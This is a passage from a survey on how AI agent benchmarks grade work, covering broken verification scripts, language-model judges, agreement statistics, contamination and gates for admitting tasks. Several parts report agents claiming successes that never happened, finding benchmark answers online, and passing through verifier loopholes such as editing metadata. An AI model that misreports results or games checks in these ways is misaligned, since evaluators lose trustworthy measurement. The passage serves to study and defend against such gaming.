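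The researchers were testing their own agent and chose which checks to replace, so these scores should not be compared with ordinary WebArena Verified results. They had also excluded 42 of 623 single-site tasks (7%) that they considered ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably, even though the tasks had already been reviewed for WebArena Verified.

The objection doesn't depend on Baya's score. Dong and colleagues argue that a verifier should test exactly what the task states. If the instruction is only to create a post, requiring a browser request adds a condition that the user never set. The network check is a reasonable way to measure how well an agent uses a browser if the benchmark states that the agent must use one, but it compares agents that work through different interfaces poorly, because an agent can fail for taking a faster route to the same result.

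### The same instruction with different starting data

A script can also be wrong because it contains an answer that was correct only for the data its author saw. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing the site's starting data while keeping the instruction and the verifier the same. It uses copies of four web services, including the project-management tool Linear and the messaging service Slack.

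In one task, the agent has to assign an item called Plot B3 to Rashida without changing its status. The status is "Active" in the original data and "Dormant" in the changed data. One verifier, written by the model DeepSeek Pro, hard-coded "Active" as the expected status. With the changed data, it rejected attempts that correctly left the status as "Dormant" and accepted one that wrongly switched it to "Active". A second verifier by the same model compared the status before and after the run and judged every attempt correctly.

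Testing the first verifier only on the original data would not have revealed the fault, however many near-misses the test included, because "Active" was the right value in that data.

Ning and colleagues had two DeepSeek models, Flash and the larger Pro, each write two verifiers for each of 48 tasks, or 96 verifiers per model. With the original data, 89 of Flash's 96 verifiers judged every attempt correctly, and 83 of those 89 still did so after the change. For Pro, 83 of the 96 judged every attempt correctly with the original data, and 80 of those 83 still did so after the change. Changes to unrelated data did not affect any verdicts.

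They also tested whether the verifiers would accept a decision that was correct before the data changed but wrong afterward. In a task about selecting files, for example, the new data might include another file that belongs in the selection. Flash's verifiers accepted 6 of 96 such decisions, and Pro's accepted 5. Including this test, 82 of Flash's 96 verifiers and 79 of Pro's gave the correct result on every test with the changed data.

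Some systems use a verifier while the agent is still working, and a wrong verdict can then do more damage than a wrong score. In a second experiment, the agent delivered its work if the verifier passed it and otherwise had up to two more chances to continue. Each verifier handled two starting points from the same run. Of the 33 verifiers that made no errors on the changed data, 32 led to correct work from both starting points, compared with only 1 of the 11 faulty verifiers. Whenever an agent spoiled correct work after a rejection, the verifier was faulty.

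Even so, the agent in this experiment succeeded most often when it was asked to continue twice, without a verifier. The verifiers' rejections came with no explanation, so the agent had no information about what to fix. More specific feedback might make the verifiers more useful.

When benchmark makers refresh a site's contents to limit contamination, the new data can make memorised answers useless. It can also make the old verifiers wrong, unless they compute the expected result from the new starting state.

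### OSWorld-Verified

Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, so their data has been subject to change from the start. The broken Chrome tasks that Zhu and colleagues found were in the original release. In July 2025, the benchmark's maintainers at XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified after fixing more than 300 problems, including changed websites, ambiguous instructions and unreliable checks.

The release updated most of the instructions and scripts, and Epoch AI reports that the maintainers have since changed another 10% of the instructions. A higher score can therefore come from a better agent, a clearer instruction or a more accurate script. For this reason, Epoch AI is uncertain how useful comparisons over time are.

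Eight tasks that use Google Drive can still fail during set-up because of network problems. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page lets researchers either configure these tasks by hand or leave them out, so some scores cover 369 tasks and others 361.

The 57 OSWorld failures in Dong and colleagues' audit came from OSWorld-Verified, so the eight false rejections and two broken tasks remained after the repairs. Such errors matter more now that the best agents fail so few tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, which leaves roughly 60 failures that someone would have to check to know how many are the agent's fault.

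### Longer tasks and partial credit in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 new tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, compare records from an email account and a bank, and respond to an email that arrives while it is working. The benchmark provides its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so most tasks don't depend on live sites.

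Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, which the verifier applies to the final state in any order. The benchmark reports both the share of tasks on which every checkpoint passes and a partial score that gives credit for the checkpoints that pass. The chart on Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page shows the first score. In XLANG Lab's tests, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%.

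As on Terminal-Bench, small errors add up when every check has to pass. If each of 27 checkpoints wrongly failed 1% of correct attempts, independently of the others, a flawless attempt would miss full completion about 24% of the time, but its average partial score would fall by only 1 point. But partial scoring can give an agent considerable credit for an expense claim it never submitted.

XLANG Lab checked each task in three stages. First, a coding agent wrote tests for the scoring program, based on the expected ways of completing the task. Two people then independently did the whole task and checked that the instruction was clear, the task was possible and the checkpoints covered the main work. Finally, several leading AI agents attempted it, which revealed solutions that the task's author had not anticipated. The team revised a task when a stage exposed a disagreement, and removed tasks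 that remained ambiguous or impossible.

The team also looked for both undeserved passes and undeserved failures. To find undeserved passes, people and coding agents searched for ways to pass without doing what the user asked, such as editing a project's metadata or the browser's stored data. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the verifier checks only the places along the route, an agent could pass with a driving route. Checking the mode of travel as well would close this loophole.

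To find undeserved failures, the team looked for correct results that lost points over harmless differences in format. If a task had a limited range of acceptable results, they loosened the check to cover that range. Otherwise they made the instruction more specific or dropped the task. More specific instructions keep the grading simple but take away some of the freedom that a real user would give the agent.

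These precautions address the faults that Dong and colleagues found in the older benchmarks, but their audit did not include OSWorld 2.0. Measuring its remaining errors would require a similar review of actual runs, preferably including both passes and failures.

Some things are still too open-ended for a script to check, such as whether an edited image looks right or an email suits the situation. For these, OSWorld 2.0 has a language model answer a list of yes-or-no questions. The answers account for 11.5% of the total score and at most half of the score on any one task. XLANG Lab accepted each set of questions only after testing it on correct results and on wrong results that closely resembled them.

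## Open-web and tool tasks graded by a language model

A language model decides a small part of the score in OSWorld 2.0, but it often decides the whole score for tasks on live websites. WebArena can check the database of its shop because the benchmark runs its own copy of the site. A benchmark can't query the database of a real retailer or airline, and a script that reads the page instead may stop working when the company redesigns its site. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Song, Sun and Su, 2025) therefore introduced a model judge, WebJudge, alongside Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

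Free-form answers also need a judge, because a string comparison rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. A language model can match differently worded answers that mean the same thing, but it also makes mistakes that a string comparison would not.

### What evidence a judge receives

A long web run can contain hundreds of screenshots, so a judge's designer has to choose what to include. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs. The first comes from WebVoyager, an older web benchmark, and the third is the one the paper introduces.

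| Judge | Model | Screenshots | List of actions | Agent's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | All, or the last 30 of a long run | No | Yes |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | Those most relevant to the task | Yes | No |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | Those most relevant to each criterion | Yes | Yes |

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because the agent may report a success that never happened. It also filters the screenshots, since a model can overlook an important one among dozens. Keeping only the last few would take less compute, but the judge could miss an earlier mistake, such as adding an unwanted warranty to the shopping cart.

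The Universal Verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. Rosset and colleagues found that a model that writes and scores the criteria in one step tends to tailor them to what the agent did. Models also add requirements that aren't in the task. The system then finds the best screenshots for each criterion, scores the run, and searches separately for harmful side effects. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence.

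It reports a process score, which measures how well the agent worked, and a yes-or-no outcome, which records whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password gets full process credit but fails on the outcome.

Some outcomes are debatable even with all the evidence. One example from Rosset and colleagues is the question of where NeurIPS 2025 takes place. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an answer may omit the secondary venue in Mexico City, so any judge's decision would conflict with one of the two views.

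### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of a judge is the share of runs on which it agrees with human graders. This can be misleading when most runs have the same result. If human graders mark 10 of 100 runs as passes, a useless judge that marks every run as a failure agrees with them 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected if the judge gave out the same number of passes at random. Then

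κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the judge that fails everything, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.90, so kappa is 0. A second judge passes 10 runs, 6 of which people also passed. They agree on those 6 passes and on 86 failures, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so kappa is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. The second judge is much better than the first, though its raw agreement is only 2 percentage points higher.

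Dong and colleagues had two models label recorded failures. The models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of runs, with a kappa of 0.71. These figures imply that the models would have agreed on about 75% of runs by chance, a high rate because most of the recorded failures were genuine.

Kappa does not show whether a judge more often passes or fails runs wrongly. *StructAgent* (2026) compares a WebJudge-style judge, built on Qwen3.5-27B, with human labels on 150 runs. The judge agreed with the labels on 129 runs (86%), wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14. These errors partly cancelled out, so the judge understated the success rate by only 4.7 points even though it got 14% of the runs wrong.

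### How often web judges pass failed runs

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on AgentRewardBench, their collection of web agent runs with expert labels. Their main measure was precision, the share of a judge's passes that the experts confirmed. The best judge, GPT-4o with a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of its passes were wrong. The benchmarks' own scripts had a precision of 83.8% but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs, while the GPT-4o judge passed 83.1%.

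The scripts did far worse on AssistantBench, whose questions require searching the open web. Only 25% of their passes were right, compared with at least 70% for 11 of the 12 judges. These percentages are rough because AssistantBench contributed just 33 tasks, but they show why benchmark makers prefer judges for open-ended answers.

A judge's precision also rises as agents improve, because there are fewer failed runs for it to pass by mistake. The share of failed runs that a judge accepts is therefore a better basis for comparing studies.

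| Judge | Runs | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Rosset and colleagues' labelled runs | At least 45% |
| WebJudge | Rosset and colleagues' labelled runs | At least 22% |
| Universal Verifier | Rosset and colleagues' labelled runs | 1–8% |
| Vision-model judge | AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% |
| Vision-model judge | OSWorld | 27.9% |
| Vision-model judge | ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% |

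The last three rows come from *VeriCUA* (October 2026). They show that a model still often accepts failed runs as successful when it only reads the record of the run.

The result in the first row is much worse than WebVoyager's own validation suggested. In that validation, the judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time on 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70. In a later comparison, the judge agreed with people 78.7% of the time, while WebJudge did so 85.7% of the time. A judge that does well on one set of sites and agents may not do as well on another.

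This applies to the Universal Verifier too. Rosset and colleagues report that it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but they developed it by checking successive versions against human labels. An expert spent three weeks on 32 experiments, raising kappa from near zero to about 0.7. Its error rates could therefore be higher on unfamiliar tasks. The three judges run on different models, so the newer model may explain part of the gain, although Rosset and colleagues credit the combination of design choices.

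Even with these reservations, the Universal Verifier is now a better guide than the AgentRewardBench result to what judges can do. Lù and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, mostly with a single prompt, though their figures still apply to scores that those judges produced. The web agent success rates that Song and colleagues reported are equally dated, because the agents are from the same period.

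A judge can also gather its own evidence. VeriCUA inspects the application before writing its checks, and it accepted 7.7% of failed runs on AndroidWorld and 13.9% on OSWorld, about half the vision-model judge's rates. It can leave a run undecided, as it did for 18% of AndroidWorld runs and 22% of OSWorld runs, and it judged 95.1% and 88.7% of the rest correctly. If a benchmark counts undecided runs as failures, some correct work loses credit, so ideally a person would review them.

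Verdicts also changed when Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the 150 runs in their audit. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. GPT-5.5 identified 8 false rejections instead of 14, and Claude identified 6 instead of 10. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, dropped from 0.71 to 0.60. An agent may have changed the right setting without describing it clearly, in which case only the screenshot confirms that it succeeded.

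Giving a judge more evidence can lower its precision. In one of Lù and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 64.5% when it saw only the final screenshot and 62.1% when it also saw the page's text. With the text, it recognised more successes but also passed more failed attempts.

### MCP-Atlas and its shared judge

A benchmark can make judging easier by splitting a long answer into separate facts. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,000 tasks that use real online services. Agents connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving language models access to tools. The tasks cover 220 tools, including web search, maps, databases and financial data.

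Each task has a list of claims that a correct answer should contain, 4.7 on average. The judge receives one claim and the agent's final answer, and marks the claim as fulfilled (1 point), partly fulfilled (0.5) or not fulfilled (0). The agent passes if its average score across the claims is at least 0.75. The judge does not see which tools the agent used, so the agent can pass however it finds the right facts.

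In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, plus the date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. Three campaigns tie for first. The five claims cover the paper's title, its abstract, the tie, the three start dates and the three localities. An agent that gets everything right except the localities scores 0.8 and passes. It would also lose no points for adding a false statement on another subject, because no claim covers it.

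Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on 500 tasks by giving it answers they already knew to be right or wrong. For the second test in the table, they set the model's temperature to zero, which minimises randomness in its output.

| Test | Correct behaviour | Tasks with an error |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Accept every claim | 25 (5%) |
| Identical input, graded twice | Give the same verdict | 72 (14.4%) |
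| A correct paraphrase | Accept | 47 (9.4%) |
| Numbers 4% off | Accept | 100 (20%) |
| Numbers 6% off | Reject | 40 (8%) |

The changed verdicts are the most serious problem, because a badly written answer cannot cause them. They also make the other rows harder to interpret, since some of the rejected paraphrases might have passed on a second grading. If 72 of 500 tasks changed between a pass and a fail, with both directions equally likely, the totals from two gradings of the same answers would typically differ by 8 or 9 tasks, or 1.7 points, which is enough to reverse a close ranking without any change in the agents.

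The last two rows test a rule in the judge's instructions that values within 5% of the claimed number match. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the instructions also call for more precision in scientific measurements and allow percentages to be off by one percentage point. For example, an answer of 10.6% instead of 10% is 6% too high but within one point. Even so, the judge rejected numbers inside the 5% limit on a fifth of the tasks. A more reliable design would have the model extract the number and a program compare it, with a tolerance set for each claim.

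All the tasks share this judge, so fixing it would improve the whole benchmark, whereas a fault in one of Terminal-Bench's test files usually affects a single task.

Bandi and colleagues had three models grade every answer from 20 agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the main judge, passed 65.4% of answers on average, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.9% and GPT-5.4 passed 62.3%. Each agent's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points between judges. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second, third or fifth depending on the judge, and did worst under the one from its own developer. The top three agents were only 4 points apart, so Bandi and colleagues treat small differences in rank as grading uncertainty. Using several judges reveals some of this uncertainty, but it can't expose mistakes that all three make.

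### Near-perfect agreement on TimeWarp

Model judges do much better when the task leaves little room for interpretation. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web. The same 231 goals are used with every design, making 1,386 tasks. Fixed checks and a GPT-5.1 judge agreed on 99.87% of the runs in which a "teacher" agent collected training examples.

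Several features make this setting easy. The sites are closed copies, so their content does not change and nothing blocks the agent. Most goals have a short answer string, even purchases, because the shop issues a unique confirmation code when the agent completes an order. The judge therefore does not have to work out from screenshots whether the order went through.

The runs were also unusually good. The teacher followed plans that people had refined, and it received the desired outcome along with the goal. The judge failed only 11 of the teacher's 768 runs, so a verifier that passed everything would have agreed with it on 98.6% of them. If the 99.87% covers all 768 runs, there was a single disagreement and kappa is about 0.95, which is still excellent. But with only 11 failures, the comparison is weak evidence of how often the judge would pass bad work from a weaker agent.

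### Changing sites and answers found online

On the live web, a task can break without any change to the benchmark. Dong and colleagues found that 5 of the 23 AssistantBench failures they audited were caused by search pages that no longer worked or by access walls. In one run, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, switched to Google and met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. Even a perfect judge would mark this run as a failure, because the user never got an answer.

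Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found obstacles of this general kind in 56.4% of failed AssistantBench runs. They counted runs that ended without a final answer, except when the agent repeated a failed action or ran out of steps. Many of these runs probably ended because the browser crashed, so the figure does not estimate how many websites had changed.

MCP-Atlas is also exposed to change because its tools connect to services that other companies run. Bandi and colleagues fix the version of each connecting program, but they warn that some tasks may become impossible or trivial as the services change. Their scores reflect the services as they were in May 2026. A fair comparison between an old agent and a new one would require running both again in the same week.

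An agent with web access can also find the benchmark's answers online. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of their runs and identified eight cases in which an AssistantBench agent found the reference answer, either on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data sets, or in a paper on a public archive. The agents did not always use what they found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the data set in one run and continued without it, and GPT-4.1 did not use an answer it found in a paper's summary.

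A verifier that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a copied answer from one the agent worked out. Cutting off the internet would prevent copying, but it would also make the task impossible. Dong and colleagues recommend recording the sources that an agent retrieves and the date for which the reference answer holds. A reviewer can then discard runs in which the agent visited the benchmark's own pages.

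Keeping some tasks private also helps. Bandi and colleagues published half of MCP-Atlas and withheld the rest. Of the 20 models, 19 scored higher on the public half, by up to 9.6 points. They caution that this is not direct evidence of contamination, because the two halves may differ in difficulty. But the gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's, and a difference in difficulty alone would not obviously affect one company's models more than the other's.

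### BrowseComp's short answers

BrowseComp avoids much of the judging problem by asking questions that are hard to research but have short answers. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote its 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science and history, and confirmed that the models of the time could not solve them.

Suppose a question asks for a television series that lasted one season, was filmed in a certain town and starred an actor who later became a mayor. An agent might have to search through hundreds of series to find it. But a person can check a proposed title against the three facts in a few minutes, and a verifier only has to compare the title with the reference answer.

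*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark in the same style, sets out the conditions that make this work. Each question must have one answer, the answer must not change over time, and public web pages must support it. Some questions combine several independent clues, as in the television example. In others, the agent must find one fact before it can look for the next.

The requirement that a question have only one correct answer is the hardest to verify. It is easy to confirm that a series fits the clues, but ruling out a second answer would mean checking every other series. If a second answer exists, the verifier will reject it when an agent finds it. BrowseComp's selection method makes such errors more likely because, like the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, it favours questions that models fail.

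A correct answer also doesn't prove that the agent searched, because the model may have learned the fact in training. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) addresses this by testing several models without internet access. Its 423 questions span 13 languages, and the evidence may be in images, audio, maps or scanned documents as well as text. People other than the authors also validated the questions. The best agent answered 31.68% correctly, and about 58% of the questions went unsolved by all five models tested with built-in search. These are the most worth rechecking, since they include any with a wrong reference answer.

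The design works only for tasks whose final answer is a fact. It can't measure whether an agent books the right table, writes a balanced report or avoids an unwanted purchase along the way. Grading those tasks still requires access to the site's records or a judge that examines the run.

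## Testing the verifier before a task is admitted

Most of the faults described so far were found only after release, when developers were already using the benchmarks to compare models. Benchmark builders can look for the same faults earlier by setting admission gates, which are checks that a task and its verifier must pass before the task enters the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues used five gates to choose tasks whose verdicts they could rely on, and Yin and colleagues used six checks for the same purpose. Combined, they give a procedure with seven gates:

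| Gate | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. The reference solution passes | A broken environment, or a verifier that rejects correct work |
| 2. A no-op fails | A verifier that gives credit for nothing |
| 3. Valid alternatives pass | A verifier that insists on details of the reference solution |
| 4. Near-misses fail | A missing or loose check |
| 5. Deleting any one check changes a verdict | Prepared attempts that leave part of the verifier untested |
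| 6. Repeated runs agree | Verdicts that depend on chance |
| 7. A person settles every mismatch | Prepared attempts with the wrong label |

Testing starts with the reference solution because the other results mean little until it passes. A verifier that rejects the correct answer will usually reject slightly wrong answers too, so those rejections don't show that it can detect errors.

In one τ²-bench task, a customer books a flight and asks to use all her free baggage allowance. She is a silver member, so the airline's policy gives her one free bag. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an AI agent wrote a verifier for this task without seeing the policy. It assumed that the cheapest fare included no bags, so its verifier rejected a correct booking. Checking the reference solution with the verifier once would have exposed the mistake.

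The no-op has to include whatever files the agent starts with. In the task about locating damage in a plate, these include a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. One AI-written verifier checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so it passed the placeholder. Another simulated damage at three known points, each 5.7 cm from the centre, and required answers within 3 cm of the damage, so the placeholder failed at the first point.

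Testing a verifier on valid alternative solutions matters most when a task has many right answers, as when two differently shaped machine parts can meet the same specification. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) therefore used alternative designs, as well as reference solutions and deliberately flawed work, to test the verifiers for *EngiWorld*, a benchmark of 1,301 tasks in professional engineering software. Yin and colleagues prepared 1,344 valid alternatives for their 222 tasks. Of these, 840 change only the presentation, and the other 504 use a different implementation or series of steps.

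Besides near-misses, Yin and colleagues included attempts that complete the task but break something that used to work, and 798 attacks meant to fool the verifier.

The fifth gate, which Zhang and colleagues also used on τ²-bench, tests the prepared attempts themselves. Yin and colleagues deleted or weakened checks in 1,410 ways, and the prepared attempts exposed every change. A deletion can go unnoticed if a second check covers the same mistake. Disabling the second check in both the original and altered verifiers before comparing them avoids this problem.

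For the sixth gate, Zhang and colleagues ran each verifier three times on the same attempts. The verdicts changed between runs for two of the 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks they tested, both from SymPy, so the team excluded those two.

Having a person settle the mismatched attempts at the last gate takes longer than dropping them, but dropping them would leave only attempts that agree with the verifier.

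Yin and colleagues also look for pairs of attempts that give the verifier identical information but carry opposite labels, since no verifier could judge both correctly. τ-bench's consent rule has this problem because asking for consent leaves no trace in the database. To fix this, the benchmark's makers would have to give the verifier more evidence or stop treating consent as part of what the score measures.

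Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and excluded 45 (17%) because the original verifiers or answer keys had confirmed faults.

### From 200 ideas to 72 tasks in GameLogicBench

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied most of these gates to game programming. In each task, an agent adds a rule to a game made with Godot, an open-source game engine. One task is to rebuild the component that moves a character. The character must be able to climb any step up to a set height, from any direction, but must not treat a taller obstacle as a step.

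The verifier runs the game in several scenarios and checks the rules at every tick, which is a single update of the simulation. The agent can preview one scenario, in which the character approaches a step from one side. In one of the scored scenarios, the character approaches from the opposite side, and there is a wall too high to climb further along the path.

Che and colleagues began with about 200 ideas. Three people kept only those whose results a program could check against a single correct value, a permitted order of events or a quantity that had to stay constant. AI agents then built a prototype of each remaining idea and compared a correct version with a naive one. An idea went forward only if the two versions behaved in clearly and consistently different ways.

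Each finished task had to pass a calibration with four kinds of solution:

- A correct solution had to pass every scenario, and not just barely.
- A second solution, written differently but with the same behaviour, also had to pass.
- A naive solution with common logic errors had to fail.
- Near-misses, each lacking exactly one required capability, had to fail in a scenario designed to expose the gap.

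If a task failed, Che and colleagues loosened or tightened the verifier or discarded the task. Another AI agent then repeated the whole calibration. In all, 122 ideas got this far, and the three reviewers admitted 72 of them, or about 36% of the original ideas. The reviewers also considered whether a task suited the benchmark and covered something new, so the other 50 did not necessarily have faulty verifiers.

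To measure what the near-misses contributed, Che and colleagues tested them on the original verifiers for 36 of the tasks, which they had built without using near-misses. These verifiers accepted 127 of 666 near-misses (19%), which revealed 24 missing checks in 19 tasks. Testing with correct solutions alone had therefore left gaps in more than half of the verifiers.

The gaps had little effect on agents' scores. When Che and colleagues added the missing checks to the results of nine models in two harnesses, only three verdicts changed from pass to fail, on two tasks and for three models. If each combination of model and harness attempted every task once, that is 3 of 648 verdicts, or less than 0.5%. The near-misses in these tests were much more likely than real attempts to pass because of a missing check, as on SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE. But with only 36 tasks, a single changed verdict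 moves a score by 2.8 points, which can reverse the order of two close models.

Che and colleagues also used the near-misses to compare two weaker versions of the verifier. One checked only the end of each run, and the other checked every tick but used only the scenario that the agent could preview.

| Weakened verifier | Near-misses accepted | Agents' failures turned into passes | Rise in average score |
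|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the final state | 35.4% | 13.1% | 8.9 points |
| Uses only the preview scenario | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.1 points |

Testing with near-misses correctly showed that the second version was worse, but it overestimated the damage from the first and underestimated the damage from the second. The underestimate probably arose because agents could test their work on the preview scenario, so most of their failures appeared only in other scenarios. The share of near-misses that a verifier accepts can therefore help a designer choose between verifiers, but it doesn't predict how many wrong attempts by agents will pass.

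### How SWE-Serve admitted 53 tasks and left out 103

In *SWE-Serve*, Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from recent changes to SGLang, a program that runs language models for many users at once. They screened 786 records of possible tasks, such as release notes and suggestions from SGLang's developers, and kept 203. These became 156 candidate tasks, and 53 of those (34%) entered the benchmark.

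Every candidate task had to run on the intended hardware. The unchanged code had to fail every test of the new behaviour and pass every test of existing behaviour, and the reference solution had to pass all the tests. For tasks that measure speed, Williams and colleagues repeated these checks on several machines because timings vary.

They then used AI agents to look for weaknesses that these checks could miss: valid solutions that the verifier rejected, shortcuts or incomplete work that it accepted, requirements that no test covered, and failures that the environment caused. People reviewed the findings and decided whether to revise a task and whether to include it.

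A candidate could be left out for any of these reasons or because it was too large. Williams and colleagues replaced 17 broad candidates with narrower tasks and had to change the verifiers of 27 candidates. The number of candidates left out, 103, therefore doesn't measure how many verifiers were faulty.

Requirements that no test covers are especially easy to miss. On 19 of the 53 tasks, some tests start the complete system and send it requests as a user would. When Williams and colleagues regraded the same 627 patches without these tests, the pass rate rose from 45.9% to 69.4%. In a task on supporting the model Gemma 4, 16 of 33 patches passed every other test but failed to serve the model correctly.

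A verifier without the full-system tests would still accept the reference solution, and it would reject a no-op as long as one remaining test covered the new behaviour. It would therefore pass the first two gates, even though it would wrongly accept nearly a quarter of all patches.

Removing any tests can raise a pass rate, so Williams and colleagues also compared the effects of removing equal numbers of full-system tests and other tests on 12 tasks. Removing 38 full-system tests turned an average of 16 failures into passes, compared with 8 when they removed 38 other tests. The pass rates differed by only 2.1 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 4.3. The full-system tests clearly catch faults that the rest of the verifier misses, but the evidence that each one catches more than an ordinary test is weak.

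### Perfect on prepared attempts, wrong on real ones

In *PRODUCTWEBBENCH*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their verifiers before release and on real runs. An agent in their benchmark builds or changes a website over several stages, and the result goes through 19 automatic checks. Before admitting a task, they confirmed that a reference solution passed and that a plausible but wrong one failed. The wrong solutions included a button that looked right but did nothing, a layout that was too wide for one screen size and an edit that removed an existing page.

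All 479 reference solutions passed and all 479 wrong solutions failed. The admission rule guaranteed this result, because any task with a different result was excluded from the pool. Wu and colleagues make the same point and caution that the result does not measure the verifier's accuracy on agents' work.

One study measured how often a verifier was wrong by drawing 720 verdicts from real runs, each the result of one check. Two raters judged the evidence again: a program, and a language model that saw the page's contents, a screenshot and the browser's error log but not the verifier's code or verdict. Both raters gave a definite answer in 359 cases and agreed in 338 of those. Measured against the labels they agreed on, the verifier's false-pass rate was 4.4% and its false-fail rate was 19.0%.

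These rates are shares of the verifier's own verdicts. The verifier failed 63 results, 12 of them wrongly. It passed the other 275, and 4.4% of those, also 12, were errors. The two kinds of error were therefore equally common, even though one percentage is more than four times the other.

Because the two kinds of error are equal in number, the agreed labels also contain 275 correct results and 63 wrong ones. The verifier accepted 12 of the 63 wrong results, so *f*, the share of wrong work it accepts, is about 0.19. On the prepared solutions, *f* was zero.

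The agreed labels could also be wrong, because no person took part in the labelling and the two raters could make the same mistake. The sample excludes cases where the raters disagreed or one gave no answer, which may be the hardest to judge. Five of the 12 wrong failures came from a screenshot check that had not been given anything to check, so those five reflect a fault in one component rather than a wider problem.

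In a separate comparison, a language model judged 555 whole runs and agreed with the verifier on 97.7% of them. In all 13 disagreements, the verifier had failed a run that the model judged successful. If the model was right each time, the verifier passed only 34 of the 47 successful runs (72%). Overall agreement was still high because nearly all the runs failed.

Admission gates miss such errors because they test the verifier only on attempts that someone thought to prepare. The same people often write the verifier, the reference solution and the wrong solutions, so all of them can depend on the same assumption. Suppose a task's author assumes that a site keeps its pictures in a certain folder. The reference solution uses that folder, and so do the wrong solutions, which are wrong for unrelated reasons. The verifier grades them all correctly, but then rejects an agent's valid solution because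 it uses a different folder.

Prepared near-misses also tend to contain one mistake each, while an agent's work can differ from the reference solution in dozens of ways at once. Including real agents' attempts in the tests, as Williams and colleagues did, helps with both problems. But later agents will produce new kinds of attempts, so someone should keep checking a sample of verdicts after release.

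### Verifiers written by language models

Writing a separate verifier for every task is slow, so benchmark makers increasingly ask language models to do it. In VerifierBench, all 19 models that Yin and colleagues tested were better at rejecting wrong attempts (at least 79%) than at accepting correct ones (at most 70%).

The share of correct attempts that the models' verifiers accepted varied by kind of task. It averaged 79.2% when the verifiers had to check which functions an agent called and with what values, 40.2% for code, and 27.7% for tasks that change the state of an environment, such as a customer service database.

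Verifiers that accepted nothing accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections across the nine models for which Yin and colleagues had detailed records. Such a verifier can look secure because it stops every attack. On tasks that change an environment's state, for example, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers accepted no attacks, but they also accepted only 23.0% of correct attempts.

The first gate would remove all of these verifiers. In a separate experiment with GPT-6-astra in four set-ups, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything, and the average acceptance rate for correct attempts was at least 64.0%. Verifiers that reject everything add nothing to that average, so the others must have accepted at least 92% of correct attempts on average (64.0/0.694). They also rejected about nine in ten wrong attempts. Running one correct solution would have separated the useless verifiers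 from a mostly sound group, but about a third of the tasks would then have had to be dropped or have their verifiers repaired.

The models could test their own drafts but often did so badly. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers from this experiment, chosen to explain the failures rather than measure how common each cause was. In eight cases, the model tested only solutions that its mistaken rule already allowed. One verifier for a Django task rejected legitimate changes to certain files, but the model's own test solution never changed those files, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake.

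In the other eight cases, no correct solution had passed, and the model submitted the verifier anyway. One verifier had to recognise three office items in a shop order. Its keyword list left out headphones, so it counted two items and rejected all nine correct attempts.

Part of the problem was that models could run code in a task's environment only 20 times, including exploratory runs. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6-astra used all 20 on 77 of 127 tasks in one harness and 98 in another. Yin and colleagues recommend reserving some runs for testing the final version of the verifier.

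Zhang and colleagues tried to improve such verifiers with Veritas, a harness for writing them. It gives the model a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of rules from fields such as finance and airline operations, and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong.

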